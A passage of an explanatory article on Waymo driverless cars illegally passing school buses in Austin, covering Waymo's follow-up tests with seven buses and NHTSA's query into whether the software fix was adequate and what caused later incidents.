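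Waymo later collected similar cases. In early December it brought two cars to an Austin car park to test them with seven school buses from different manufacturers. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a company statement about gathering data on different light patterns and conditions. Waymo may have wanted to check how its software read the lights, but NHTSA has not attributed the violations to perception. Waymo also ran these tests after the fix had reached every car, which is late to find out whether it works on other buses.

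NHTSA opened its query to judge whether the remedy was adequate and to identify what caused the later incidents. The cars' logs should help with both. If they show that the software again decided the car was blocking the bus, Waymo understood the fault but did not remove it. If they show something else, the repair may have fixed the fault it targeted, and the engineers know that the remaining errors occur but not yet why.
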